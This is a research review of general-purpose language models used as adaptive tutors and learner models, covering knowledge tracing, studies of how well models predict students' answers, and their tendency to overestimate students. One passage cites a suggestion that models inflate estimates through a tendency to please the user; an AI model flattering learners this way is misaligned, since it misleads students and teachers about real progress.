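# Safety risks of general-purpose language models as tutors and learner models

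## How adaptive tutoring works and where general-purpose models enter it

An adaptive tutor is a computer program that fits its teaching to what each student seems to know. For decades the usual kind was the intelligent tutoring system, which specialists build for one subject and which continually estimates each student's skills. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many students have turned to general-purpose language models, which developers train for broad use and not specifically to teach. Schools and companies also use these models to judge what learners know, often without checking the judgements against data from real students.

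Some education researchers regard this as a safety problem. They fear that the models overestimate learners, who then lose help too early or get work that is too advanced. But other evidence suggests that the same models often help too much.

### One exercise in an intelligent tutoring system

After each answer, an adaptive tutor updates its estimate of the student, then chooses the next task and how much help to give. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018), a historical survey, follows the researcher Kurt VanLehn in dividing this work into two loops. The inner loop runs within a task, where the program gives feedback on each step, offers hints and assesses what the student knows. The outer loop runs between tasks and picks the next one from the student's history. Researchers call the estimate of the student the learner model or student model. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled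 Systems* (2020) explains that in VanLehn's scheme, the inner loop updates this model and the outer loop relies on it.

To solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, a student should multiply out the bracket to get 6x + 12 − 2 = 16, which gives x = 1. A student who multiplies only the first term by 3 writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 and gets x = 7/3.

An intelligent tutoring system compares this line with a stored map of acceptable steps and finds no match. It attributes the error to one skill, multiplying out a bracket, and lowers its estimated probability that the student has mastered that skill. The usual technique is knowledge tracing, which estimates mastery of each skill from the sequence of right and wrong answers. In an invented example with typical figures, a student who lacks the skill guesses right 20% of the time, a student who has it slips 10% of the time, and each attempt brings a 10% chance of learning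 it. An estimate of 0.60 then falls to 0.24 after the wrong line.

The program offers a hint, perhaps a question about which terms the 3 multiplies. When the student has finished the equation, the outer loop sets another exercise of the same type because the estimate for brackets is low. Three correct answers without help would raise the estimate to 0.63, then 0.90, then 0.98. Many systems declare mastery at 0.95, so the program would then move on, say to equations with x on both sides. The program records a number for every decision, which a teacher or researcher can later compare with what the student did.

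### The vocabulary of help

The hint about the 3 is scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets a student do what they cannot yet do alone. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross gave the word this sense in 1976, in a study of how an adult tutor helped young children with a building task. Fading is the gradual removal of support as the student shows they can manage without it, and premature fading removes it before they can. Contingency, which Wood went on to study, means adjusting support to what the student has just done, with more after a failure and less after a success.

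Teachers often explain the purpose of adaptive tutoring with the zone of proximal development, an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between what learners achieve independently and what they accomplish with support. Tasks in this gap are worth setting with help, because students can do easier tasks alone and can't do harder ones even with help.

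The zone differs from student to student, so a tutor can give too little help or too much. The student whose estimate is 0.24 may be lost without the hint, but for a student at 0.98 the same hint is over-scaffolding, which is support that takes over thinking the student could have done.

### The same exercise in a chat

Now the student pastes the equation and the faulty line into a chatbot and asks what went wrong. A typical reply would explain that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, show the corrected line and invite the student to carry on. The student answers "oh right, x = 1", and the chatbot congratulates them and gives them a harder equation.

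The program completed the whole cycle without storing an estimate of the student. It generated each reply from the text of the conversation (some products also save notes from earlier chats) and from patterns learned in training. Yet the replies make sense only under certain assumptions about the student. A one-line reminder suits someone who understands brackets but was careless, and does little for a student who has never understood why the 3 applies twice. By setting a harder equation, the program in effect treated the student as having mastered the skill, based on one answer the student gave after seeing the corrected line. The tutoring system in the worked example above waited for three unaided answers.

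Borchers and Shou tried to measure how much of the available information about a student affects such replies. They took 75 real scenarios from an intelligent tutoring system, including the bracket equation. Each contained the problem, the student's correct and incorrect steps, the system's hints and the skills involved. They then made five more versions of each scenario, each with one of these elements missing, and gave all 450 versions to three language models (two sizes of Llama 3, and GPT-4o). They compared the 1,350 replies using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and found that the replies changed reliably only when the student's incorrect steps were missing. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in detail in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*.

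Hooshyar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models respond to surface text and adapt little to deeper information about the learner. That interpretation is fair but a little strong. A model that can solve the equation may not need the system's hint, so its reply may reasonably stay the same. Measuring similarity of meaning can also miss large differences in how much of the answer two replies give away. In addition, all three models date from 2024. The experiment does show that these models used the visible mistake, which is the minimum that contingent help requires.

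### Tutor and learner model

A chatbot used for tutoring has two roles. As a tutor, it explains, asks questions, gives hints and encourages the student. As a learner model, it assesses the student to determine what is worth saying. An intelligent tutoring system assigns these roles to separate components. In a chatbot, a single model performs both at once, and it assesses the student implicitly, whether or not anyone has asked it to.

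Language models are good at producing explanations, examples and personal feedback. Hooshyar and colleagues argue that tracing what a student knows over weeks of practice is a fundamentally different job, and that success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The text on which developers train these models contains few records of students learning step by step.

People can also explicitly ask a language model to judge a student, by giving it the student's past answers and asking whether the next one will be right. Most tests of whether models overestimate students take this form, because researchers can score the predictions. But this tests a chatbot tutor only indirectly, since a model might predict badly and still pitch its help at a sensible level in conversation, or the reverse.

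### Four kinds of AI tutor

Products called AI tutors differ in what their makers have added to the language model. A plain chatbot has nothing added, so a student who asks a question gets the same sort of answer as anyone else.

A prompted study mode is the same model with standing instructions to teach, for example by asking guiding questions and holding back the solution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that tools with such features can support more durable learning than general chatbots do (Hürriyet Daily News, *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*).

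Besides setting a tutor's tone, a prompt can supply an explicit record of the student, in words and marks rather than the per-skill probabilities used in knowledge tracing. Cohn and colleagues built a tutor called Inquizzitor on GPT-4o and used it with 104 sixth-graders at a school in Nashville. Its prompt held the curriculum, the marking scheme, and the student's answers with the model's scores and reasons for them. The system added each new message from the student to this evidence, and it was designed to give less scaffolding as the student gained confidence and met goals.

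Pedagogical fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples or rewards meant to make it teach well. The model may learn to ask better questions in general without gaining a better understanding of the particular student. Hooshyar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model to predict students' answers, which addresses the separate task of judging what a student knows.

In a hybrid tutor, a separate learner model estimates the student's knowledge and a language model conducts the conversation. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend this arrangement in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*. In one version from their 2025 paper, the knowledge-tracing component passes its current estimate to the language model, which then words a hint to match. The language model can also supply data to the tracing component. Scarlatos and colleagues, whose work the same paper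 describes, had a language model label tutoring dialogues so that a specialised component could do the tracing.

Research prototypes vary on this point. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of studies, records whether each study's tutor has an explicit model of the student and whether its actions depend on that model. It codes the tutors of Kestin and colleagues (2025) and Nam and colleagues (2025) as following an explicit teaching policy without such a model, and those of Wang and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026) as having both.

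### How many students use them

The broadest figures come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took in 2025. According to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The detailed chapter, *Student school life and beyond*, reports that about one student in five uses them almost daily for schoolwork. Only 14% said they never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. The most common purpose was "To help me learn", ahead of researching a topic, drafting text and summarising.

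National surveys found similar results. In Germany, the JIM survey questioned 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 in the early summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 75% of the AI users among them had used it for homework or learning, or about 69% of the whole sample. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* cites a Pew survey in which 54% of U.S. 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for schoolwork. Pew's 2024 figure was 26%, but that question covered only ChatGPT, so the growth is probably smaller than it looks.

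Younger children use chatbots too, although the popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that almost half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, counting use of any kind. Some governments are promoting adoption. Estonia's AI Leap programme, for example, requires high schools to bring AI into their teaching.

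PISA asked about "AI chatbots (e.g. ChatGPT)", so its figures don't distinguish plain chat from a study mode. They also don't cover cases where schools and companies use language models to assess students, possibly without the students knowing.

### The argument in five premises

The case against leaving tutoring to a general-purpose model draws heavily on the work of Hooshyar and colleagues. The full argument, including the specific worry about overestimation, depends on all five of its premises.

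1. *Adaptation depends on an estimate of the student.* In a weak form this is hard to deny, since help cannot fit a student about whom the tutor has no information. Hooshyar and colleagues want something stronger, an explicit estimate that the system maintains over time. Human tutors do without written probabilities, so the stronger form needs evidence of its own.

2. *General-purpose models estimate students poorly, and too high.* Hooshyar and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict students' next answers in an online mathematics platform. It picked out 95% of the cases that the study labels high performers and only 20% of the low performers. Cohn and colleagues suggest a possible cause in the tendency of models to please the user. Against this stands a study by Li and colleagues, which Hooshyar and colleagues discuss: GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched specialised neural networks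 at predicting a single next answer when the prompt described the exercises in words. Inquizzitor, too, agreed closely with human markers on written answers, though it had a marking scheme to work from.

3. *The estimate drives decisions about support and difficulty.* In an intelligent tutoring system it does so by design. For a chatbot somebody has to show it. A model that explains everything to everyone could hold a wildly inflated view of a student and never withdraw help too early, and this is why evidence of excessive help matters so much to the argument.

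4. *Wrong decisions harm learning.* The term for such damage is pedagogical harm: a tutor's conduct sets learning back even though its content is correct and inoffensive. Hooshyar and colleagues warn that early misjudgements can delay support or trigger interventions that the student did not need. But students can ask for more help and teachers can step in, so the size of the harm is a matter for trials with real students.

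5. *Learner data repairs what prompting and general training do not.* Grounding a tutor in learner data means building, correcting or testing it with records of how real students think and perform. When Hooshyar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 320,000 recorded answers, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in advance rose from 0.69 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small knowledge-tracing network trained on the same records reached 0.83. The data plainly helped, and helped most in a model built for the purpose. Whether a much stronger language model would still need it is a separate question, and the result of Li and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it.

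## Learner models: estimating what a student knows

Strictly, a learner model is a value for each skill, such as the 0.24 for multiplying out brackets, and a rule for updating that value after each new answer from the student. Some researchers also use the term to include misconceptions and feelings, but comparisons between language models and older methods have mostly been about knowledge.

A chatbot may store other things that are easy to confuse with a learner model. A chat history contains the student's mistakes, but no judgement of whether the student slipped or never understood. A student profile ("aged 13, finds algebra hard") does not change with the student's answers. A prediction of the student's next answer is closer to a learner model, and researchers often use it as a substitute because they can check it against what the student did. But it concerns a single exercise. A student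 who knows nothing about brackets may still guess right one time in five, so a good prediction would be a 20% chance of a correct answer, while a good estimate of mastery would be near zero.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, is the classic way to estimate mastery from a student's answers. It assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. Nobody can observe this directly, so the program keeps a probability, P, that the student has the skill. The method needs four numbers per skill, which *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on simulating students, lists as prior, learn, slip and guess. The prior is the value of P before the first answer. The other three, which appeared in the bracket example, are the chance of learning the skill at any one attempt (T), of answering wrong despite having it (S), and of guessing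 right without it (G).

Each answer changes P in two steps. Bayes' rule first revises P in the light of the answer. After a right answer:

P′ = P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G]

After a wrong answer:

P′ = PS / [PS + (1 − P)(1 − G)]

The top of each fraction is the chance that the student has the skill and gives that answer. The bottom is the overall chance of that answer. The second step allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the attempt:

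new P = P′ + (1 − P′)T

Suppose a student has a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and answers wrong, wrong, right. For the first answer, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the denominator is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59, so P′ is about 0.05. The learning step then raises the estimate to about 0.15.

| Answer | P before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
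|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The right answer more than triples the estimate, because a student without the skill would answer correctly only 20% of the time. But at P = 0.44, it is still more likely than not that the student lacks the skill. Two more right answers would raise P to 0.80 and then just past 0.95, the usual threshold for mastery. The predicted chance that the next answer is right is P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G. With P at 0.44, this is 0.51, slightly higher than P itself.

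The second wrong answer hardly changes the estimate. With these settings, a long run of wrong answers would leave P at about 0.11. An estimate that started below that would rise after a wrong answer, because the learning step would raise it more than the wrong answer lowered it. A rise after a wrong answer is therefore not always a fault, which matters for one of the measures below.

Developers usually fit the four numbers to earlier students' records, so the method depends on learner data from the start. Its great advantage is that a teacher can follow the arithmetic from any answer to any estimate. But its assumptions are crude. In their 2026 paper, Hooshyar and colleagues object that mastery is not all or nothing, and that the standard version ignores forgetting and any influence of one skill on another. The method also doesn't use what the tutor says to the student, and neither do most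 of its successors. *StudentSim* identifies only one variety of knowledge tracing that uses the tutor's words.

### Deep knowledge tracing

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which replaces these formulas with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a student's answers one at a time and carries forward a summary of them, a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each answer is coded by skill and by whether it was right, so 149 skills need 298 codes. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) writes the update as h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state h_t depends on the previous state h_{t−1} and the latest answer x_t. From this state, the network calculates the chance of a right answer on every skill, including skills the student hasn't yet tried.

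Training adjusts the function f until the predictions fit the records of thousands of students. The network can therefore learn, without anyone programming it in, that students who do well on brackets tend to do well on equations.

The usual score for such predictions is AUC, the probability that a model, given one right answer and one wrong answer, rates the right one as more likely to be correct. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) says deep knowledge tracing attracted attention with a reported 25% gain in AUC over the best earlier result on data from ASSISTments, an online maths platform for schools. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) reports AUCs of above 0.80 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing.

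Later comparisons found smaller differences. *Towards Modeling Learner Performance with Large Language Models* (Neshaei, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reported scores of 0.75 for the network and 0.71 for Bayesian tracing on ASSISTments records from 2009. A simple logistic regression, using mainly counts of each student's right and wrong answers, scored 0.76, so having learner data seems to matter more than having a deep network.

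The network has no readable equivalent of P. According to *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019), it predicts answers and doesn't estimate underlying knowledge, so the researchers averaged its predictions within each skill to get something like mastery. By the strict definition above, even the specialised alternative to language models is only loosely a learner model. Its predictions also sometimes fall after a right answer or rise after a wrong one. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that traces this to the network's structure. They also cite work by Cui and colleagues in which performance dropped substantially when the test data was balanced between right and wrong answers, which suggests that some of the network's apparent skill came from predicting whichever outcome was more common.

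A good AUC also doesn't show when a student should move on. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) points out that two models can predict equally well but spread their probabilities differently, so the same threshold can move students on at different times.

### Llama 3 against a specialised network

The most detailed comparison with a general-purpose language model is the December 2025 experiment by Hooshyar and colleagues. They used ASSISTments records from the 2009–10 school year. Excluding exercises that involved more than one skill left about 450,000 answers from nearly 8,000 students. They split the data by student, so no test student appeared in training. The test set held 43,470 answers from 724 students.

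The researchers compared a deep knowledge tracing network with two versions of Llama 3 8B, the released model and one fine-tuned on the training records. The prompt listed the student's earlier exercises, each with its number, the name of the skill and whether the student was right. It ended with the number and skill of the next exercise, for which the model had to reply 1 or 0. The researchers calculated a probability from the model's internal scores for those two replies, so they didn't have to rely on any percentage the model might state in words.

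| Measure | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B as released | Llama 3 8B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Early errors, steady students | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Late errors, steady students | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Early errors, fluctuating students | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Late errors, fluctuating students | 27% | 38% | 34% |
| Volatility | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
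| Wrong-direction updates | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Training time | 51 seconds | none | 198 hours |

A program that always predicted that the student would answer correctly would be 59% accurate. Llama as released was only slightly more accurate.

The error rates are reported separately for steady students, who switched between right and wrong answers at most once, and fluctuating ones. Hooshyar and colleagues stress the early errors, because a tutor has to make its first decisions about support with little evidence. For steady students, though, the gap between the models was widest late in the sequence. The specialised network cut its errors from 30% to 12% as answers accumulated, while fine-tuned Llama went from 36% to 25% and ended no better than Llama without fine-tuning.

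The researchers also measured volatility, the average size of the change in a student's estimate from one attempt at a skill to the next, and counted wrong-direction updates, where the estimate falls after a right answer or rises after a wrong one. Llama as released had low volatility, but half its updates went in the wrong direction, which is no better than chance. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the share of wrong-direction updates but more than doubled volatility.

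One test student answered three questions in a row correctly on multiplying and dividing integers. The fine-tuned model raised its estimate, dropped it to 50% after another right answer, then raised it back up to 85%. Over the student's 45 answers, the researchers counted 19 such inconsistencies for fine-tuned Llama and nine for the network.

Fine-tuning took about 198 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The network trained in under a minute on one modest graphics processor, or in about 18 minutes on an ordinary processor. A school or small company could retrain the network whenever its exercises changed.

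### How fair the comparison was

Llama 3 8B was a small model, and dated by the time the paper appeared. Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. They chose it because it had done comparatively well in earlier tutoring studies, including Borchers and Shou's. But Hooshyar and colleagues themselves argue that giving sound tutoring replies is a different task from forecasting answers.

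The prompt is a bigger problem, because a label like "Quiz 3950" means nothing to a language model, whereas a chatbot tutor normally sees the exercise itself. The design is reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was to give both systems the same information. The results show that this model can't replace a specialised network on a platform's log files, but they are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that can read 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 and the student's faulty line of working.

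The paper also overstates the network's results. Its abstract calls the network's updates "stable, directionally correct", but 41% of them went the wrong way by the paper's own measure, only nine percentage points fewer than for Llama as released. Some of these updates may be defensible. A student often practises other skills between two attempts at the same one, and the network is supposed to learn from that practice too. Even in Bayesian tracing, as the worked example showed, an estimate can properly rise after a mistake. But the same defences would apply to Llama, and a tutor that relied on either model would often adjust its estimate of the student in a direction that a teacher would find hard to understand.

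The 0.83 may not generalize. Neshaei and colleagues got 0.75 from deep knowledge tracing on a different version of the 2009 data, and Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that results on this dataset are known to depend on how researchers prepare it. The experiment used the same records for all three systems, so their ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps between their scores.

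### Larger models and meaningful text

Before Hooshyar's experiment, two studies from 2024 had reached opposite conclusions about whether language models could do this job.

Neshaei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on three datasets without fine-tuning it and got AUCs of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50. Predicting that students would carry on as before gave AUCs of 0.60 to 0.65. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model reached 0.68 to 0.71, roughly level with Bayesian tracing, while deep knowledge tracing scored 0.75 to 0.83. The prompts contained even less information than Hooshyar's. They gave GPT-3.5 only the number of the current question and the student's running totals of right and wrong answers, so nothing in them showed what the student found difficult.

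Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Few-shot Knowledge Tracing*, gave their models much more information. They showed each model between four and 16 of a student's earlier answers, in some versions with the full text of the exercises. The model first wrote a rough learner model, rating the student's mastery of each concept as good, fair or fail, and then predicted one further answer.

With this help, the larger models matched the specialised ones. On one set of online course data, GLM-4, a Chinese model, was right 85% of the time, against 82% for the best specialised network. On a large set of Chinese school exercises the scores were about 85% and 84%, and on a small set of fraction problems GPT-4 scored 80% against 81%. Given 16 earlier answers from the school exercises, GLM-4 was right 75% of the time without the text of the questions and 85% with it. Size also mattered, since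 a six-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 54% on the two larger datasets. That model is close in size to the Llama that Hooshyar and colleagues tested.

These results are promising, but the test was small, with 50 students in each of three runs. Li and colleagues reported the best of several prompt set-ups for each language model, so the results are somewhat better than a tutor's developer should expect. The models replied only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't calculate AUC. In one published example, GPT-4 treated a student's correct answer as wrong, then explained the supposed mistake.

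Hooshyar and colleagues reply that a model can predict a single answer without keeping a coherent picture of the student over a long series. The objection is fair, because a learner model has to keep such a picture, but it doesn't justify their own choice of prompt. The obvious next test would combine a long history with readable exercises and a larger model.

### Tests published in 2026

Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly that test in *FoundationalASSIST*. They released 1.7 million ASSISTments interactions with the question text and the students' answers, so a model's input could include a specific error, such as writing 27 where the answer was 12. They gave four open models the complete earlier histories of 500 students, including hints and timestamps. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, all about ten times the size of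 Hooshyar's Llama.

Their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than chance, but the researchers' choice of questions made the task unusually hard. From each group of ten consecutive problems, they took the first one the student got right and the first one the student got wrong. Strong and weak students therefore contributed similar mixtures of right and wrong answers, so knowing that a student was generally strong helped very little. A specialised network would probably also have scored lower on such a sample than on an ordinary one, and the main results compare the language models only with the rule of always predicting success. These scores shouldn't be compared with Hooshyar's 0.83.

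The models did no better with 400 of a student's earlier answers than with 50. A system that was building up an estimate of the student should have improved at least a little with the other 350.

*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialised networks on the same students, using records from the maths platform Eedi. The language models received the wording of each question and at least ten earlier answers. The three specialised networks predicted 72% to 73% of answers correctly. The figure was 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 65% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for GPT-4o-mini. Using only each question's average success rate, with no information about the student, also gave 66.5%.

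This partly answers the complaint about meaningless exercise numbers, though all three language models were small and cheap. Eedi employs several of the researchers and built one of the networks, but the two well-known networks did almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on the company's product. In the same study, a Llama model with only one billion parameters reached 71% after fine-tuning on student records, far above the larger models that had only a prompt and within two points of the best network. At the scale the researchers considered, 100,000 students with 40 predictions each, the networks would cost less than $2 a year to run, while the language models would cost between about $1,200 and $25,000.

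In the most recent of these tests, from a November 2026 dissertation, Karbasi prompted a language model to reason about a student's history and then give the probability that the next answer would be right. The model ranked answers better than chance, though Karbasi calls the study preliminary. The prompts used the dataset's own skill labels, some of them vague or noisy, so the model again had less information than a tutor would.

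Language models that relied on a prompt alone did poorly in the tests by Worden and colleagues and Bhattacharyya and colleagues, and on the Eedi records they trailed models trained on student data. Both teams tested only language models from 2024 or 2025, so it is harder to say how much of the gap the strongest models of late 2026 would close. Better reasoning may not help much, because solving an exercise is different from predicting who will get it wrong. When Worden and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen, the one that reasoned at length before answering scored 0.555, and the other scored 0.539.

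Access to learner data has helped more. *RAG-KT* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the student's own history and relevant records from other learners. Using GPT-4o for the final prediction, the system scored above deep knowledge tracing on every reported measure across three datasets. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before most of the models that did poorly with only a prompt, so its success is more likely due to the extra records than to a more capable model. The result is encouraging for the use of language models as learner models, but it also supports the view that they need data from real students.

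Language models may have an advantage where such data is scarce. A new course has no past students to train on, so a network that identifies exercises only by number starts with no information about them. *CLST*, a study of a language model trained as a knowledge tracer, found significant gains in prediction with records from fewer than 100 students. That amount of data may be more realistic for a teacher with a few classes and a newly written set of exercises than the hundreds of thousands of answers in the ASSISTments data.

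A language model can also use other software to do the calculation. In *Predicting Learning Performance with Large Language Models* (2024), a study of adult literacy lessons, GPT-4 received learners' results and could choose and run a statistical or machine-learning method to predict their next ones. Bayesian tracing takes only a few lines of code, so a chatbot that can run programs could calculate P for each skill and keep it up to date. Its developers would still have to supply student records for setting the slip, guess and learning rates, and make sure the tutor acted on the result.

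## Calibration: predicting more success than students achieve

AUC depends only on the rank order of a model's predictions. Halving every prediction, or moving them all closer to 100% while keeping their order, would not change the score. A model with a good AUC can therefore still predict far more success than students achieve, and detecting this error requires a different measure.

### Calibration, discrimination and consistency

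A model is well calibrated if students succeed about 70% of the time when it predicts a 70% chance of success, and likewise at every other level. The simplest summary is calibration bias, which is the average predicted chance of success minus the share of answers that students got right. A positive value means the model overestimates students.

AUC measures discrimination, the ability to tell the answers students will get right from the ones they will get wrong. Consistency, a separate property, is whether a model makes the same prediction when asked again. Researchers often test this by asking twice, because language models generate text partly at random.

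Suppose students get four of ten steps right, and three invented models predict every step. Asked again, each model gives exactly the same predictions.

| Model | Predicted chance of success | Average | Calibration bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every step | 80% | +0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% for every step | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% for the four right steps, 70% for the six wrong ones | 78% | +0.38 | 1 |

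Model A's predictions are perfectly consistent but badly wrong. Model B has no bias, but a tutor can't use it to identify which steps need help. Model C overestimates success almost as much as Model A, but it is the most useful of the three because anyone with a few records of real students could rescale its predictions, whereas no rescaling would help Model A.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model predicts a 50% success rate for each of two students, but one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, its calibration bias is zero even though it underestimated the first student by 30 percentage points and overestimated the second by 30.

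### The think-aloud study

The most direct measurement of this bias in a tutoring setting comes from *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026). The paper uses records of ten university students thinking aloud as they solved stoichiometry problems (working out the quantities of substances in a chemical reaction) in tutoring software. The records contain 630 utterances, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong.

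The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get the next step right. One version of the prompt contained only what the student had just said. The other added the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen the student was using and the software's feedback. In a separate experiment the model answered only yes or no. The researchers then repeated everything with WizardLM-2, a small open model. The students got about 36% of the steps right.

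| Model and form of prediction | Context | Predicted success | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, probability | Little | 69% | +0.325 |
| GPT-4.1, probability | More | 83% | +0.468 |
| GPT-4.1, yes or no | Little | 42% | +0.057 |
| GPT-4.1, yes or no | More | 56% | +0.198 |
| WizardLM-2, probability | Little | 82% | +0.452 |
| WizardLM-2, probability | More | 91% | +0.548 |
| WizardLM-2, yes or no | Little | 88% | +0.516 |
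| WizardLM-2, yes or no | More | 74% | +0.378 |

With more context, GPT-4.1 predicted 83% success where students achieved 36%. The added context slightly improved its ability to tell right steps from wrong ones, raising its AUC from 0.528, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, to 0.572, which is barely above it. Its predictions were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.77 between repeated runs. It most resembles model A of the three invented models.

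The size of the bias depends partly on how hard the steps were. A model that discriminates this poorly is mostly giving a default estimate. A default of 75% would produce a bias of +0.39 on these chemistry steps, but only about +0.09 on the Eedi maths records, where students got 66.5% of answers right. A developer therefore can't correct GPT-4.1's estimates in another course by subtracting 0.468. The bias is still a problem for tutoring because it is larger on hard steps, where students most need the tutor to notice that they are struggling.

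Ten students in one subject is a very small sample. The significance tests compare steps, so they provide little evidence about whether another ten students would produce the same result. The prompts were deliberately minimal, and the one with little context gave the model almost nothing to judge from. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Borchers and colleagues present their results as a description of how off-the-shelf models behave by default, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. They warn that a tutor acting on such estimates might withdraw support too early, but they did not test tutoring decisions.

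### Why yes-or-no answers looked better

With little context, GPT-4.1's yes-or-no answers had almost no overall bias. It predicted success on 42% of steps, and students succeeded on 36%. But students succeeded on only 38.5% of the steps where it predicted success, hardly more often than on the other steps. Its answers were 54% accurate, while always predicting failure would have been 64% accurate.

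The probability predictions also contradict the yes-or-no predictions. The precision and F1 scores in the paper imply that GPT-4.1, when given little context, assigned a probability above one half to about 78% of the steps. When asked directly about the same steps, it answered yes for 42%. Some of the overestimation therefore seems to come from how the model turns a judgement into a number. Hooshyar and colleagues used Llama's internal scores partly to avoid this kind of problem.

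Asking for a yes or no does not avoid the bias in every model. WizardLM-2's yes-or-no answers were also strongly biased, and they were worse with little context than with more, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4.1.

### Larger datasets, and a case of underestimation

The closest thing to a replication is a test by Worden and colleagues, which produced about 27,000 predictions per model. They report an "optimism bias", which was most extreme in Llama 3.3 70B. It correctly predicted 85% of the right answers but only 13% of the wrong ones. Overall, it predicted success about 85% of the time, while students succeeded 51% of the time.

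The other three models are harder to interpret. By the same arithmetic, GPT-OSS-120B predicted success about 63% of the time, and the two versions of Qwen about 60% and 53%. Students got 51% right in this deliberately balanced sample, but 61.5% right across the whole dataset. A model that predicted success at the whole-dataset rate would therefore seem about ten points too optimistic on this sample. Llama clearly overestimated students, while GPT-OSS-120B's predictions may look too high only because the sample was unusual.

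The Eedi study points both ways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues remark that the language models failed to infer that students tend to answer correctly, which sounds like underestimation. They did not report calibration bias. But their accuracy and F1 scores together determine roughly how often each model predicted success:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 66.5% |
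| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o-mini underestimated students by about 20 points, and Gemini overestimated them by about as much. The remark by Bhattacharyya and colleagues fits GPT-4o-mini but not Gemini.

Overestimation is common in these tests, and sometimes very large, but it isn't universal. A school that knows only that a product uses a language model can't tell whether it will overestimate or underestimate students' success. These tests also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

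### The expert blind spot

Experts often overlook beginners' misconceptions and assume knowledge that beginners lack, a tendency psychologists call the expert blind spot. Borchers and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar weakness because of the text they are trained on. Experts write most textbooks and worked solutions and leave out the false starts, so the training text contains many correct solutions and relatively few abandoned attempts. Worden and colleagues give much the same explanation for the optimism they found.

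The explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. The chemistry results fit poorly with one simple version, in which a model's own ability in the subject causes the error, because WizardLM-2 is much weaker than GPT-4.1 but overestimated students more in every condition. This objection doesn't apply to the version based on training text, because both models learned from expert writing.

Borchers and colleagues also point to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Students lose track, stop mid-sentence and forget what they were calculating. A language model has no comparable limit. It also feels no frustration or self-doubt, which affect what students try next. These differences may better explain how models talk when they imitate students than why they overestimate students' probability of success, since a model can estimate that probability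 without imitating anyone.

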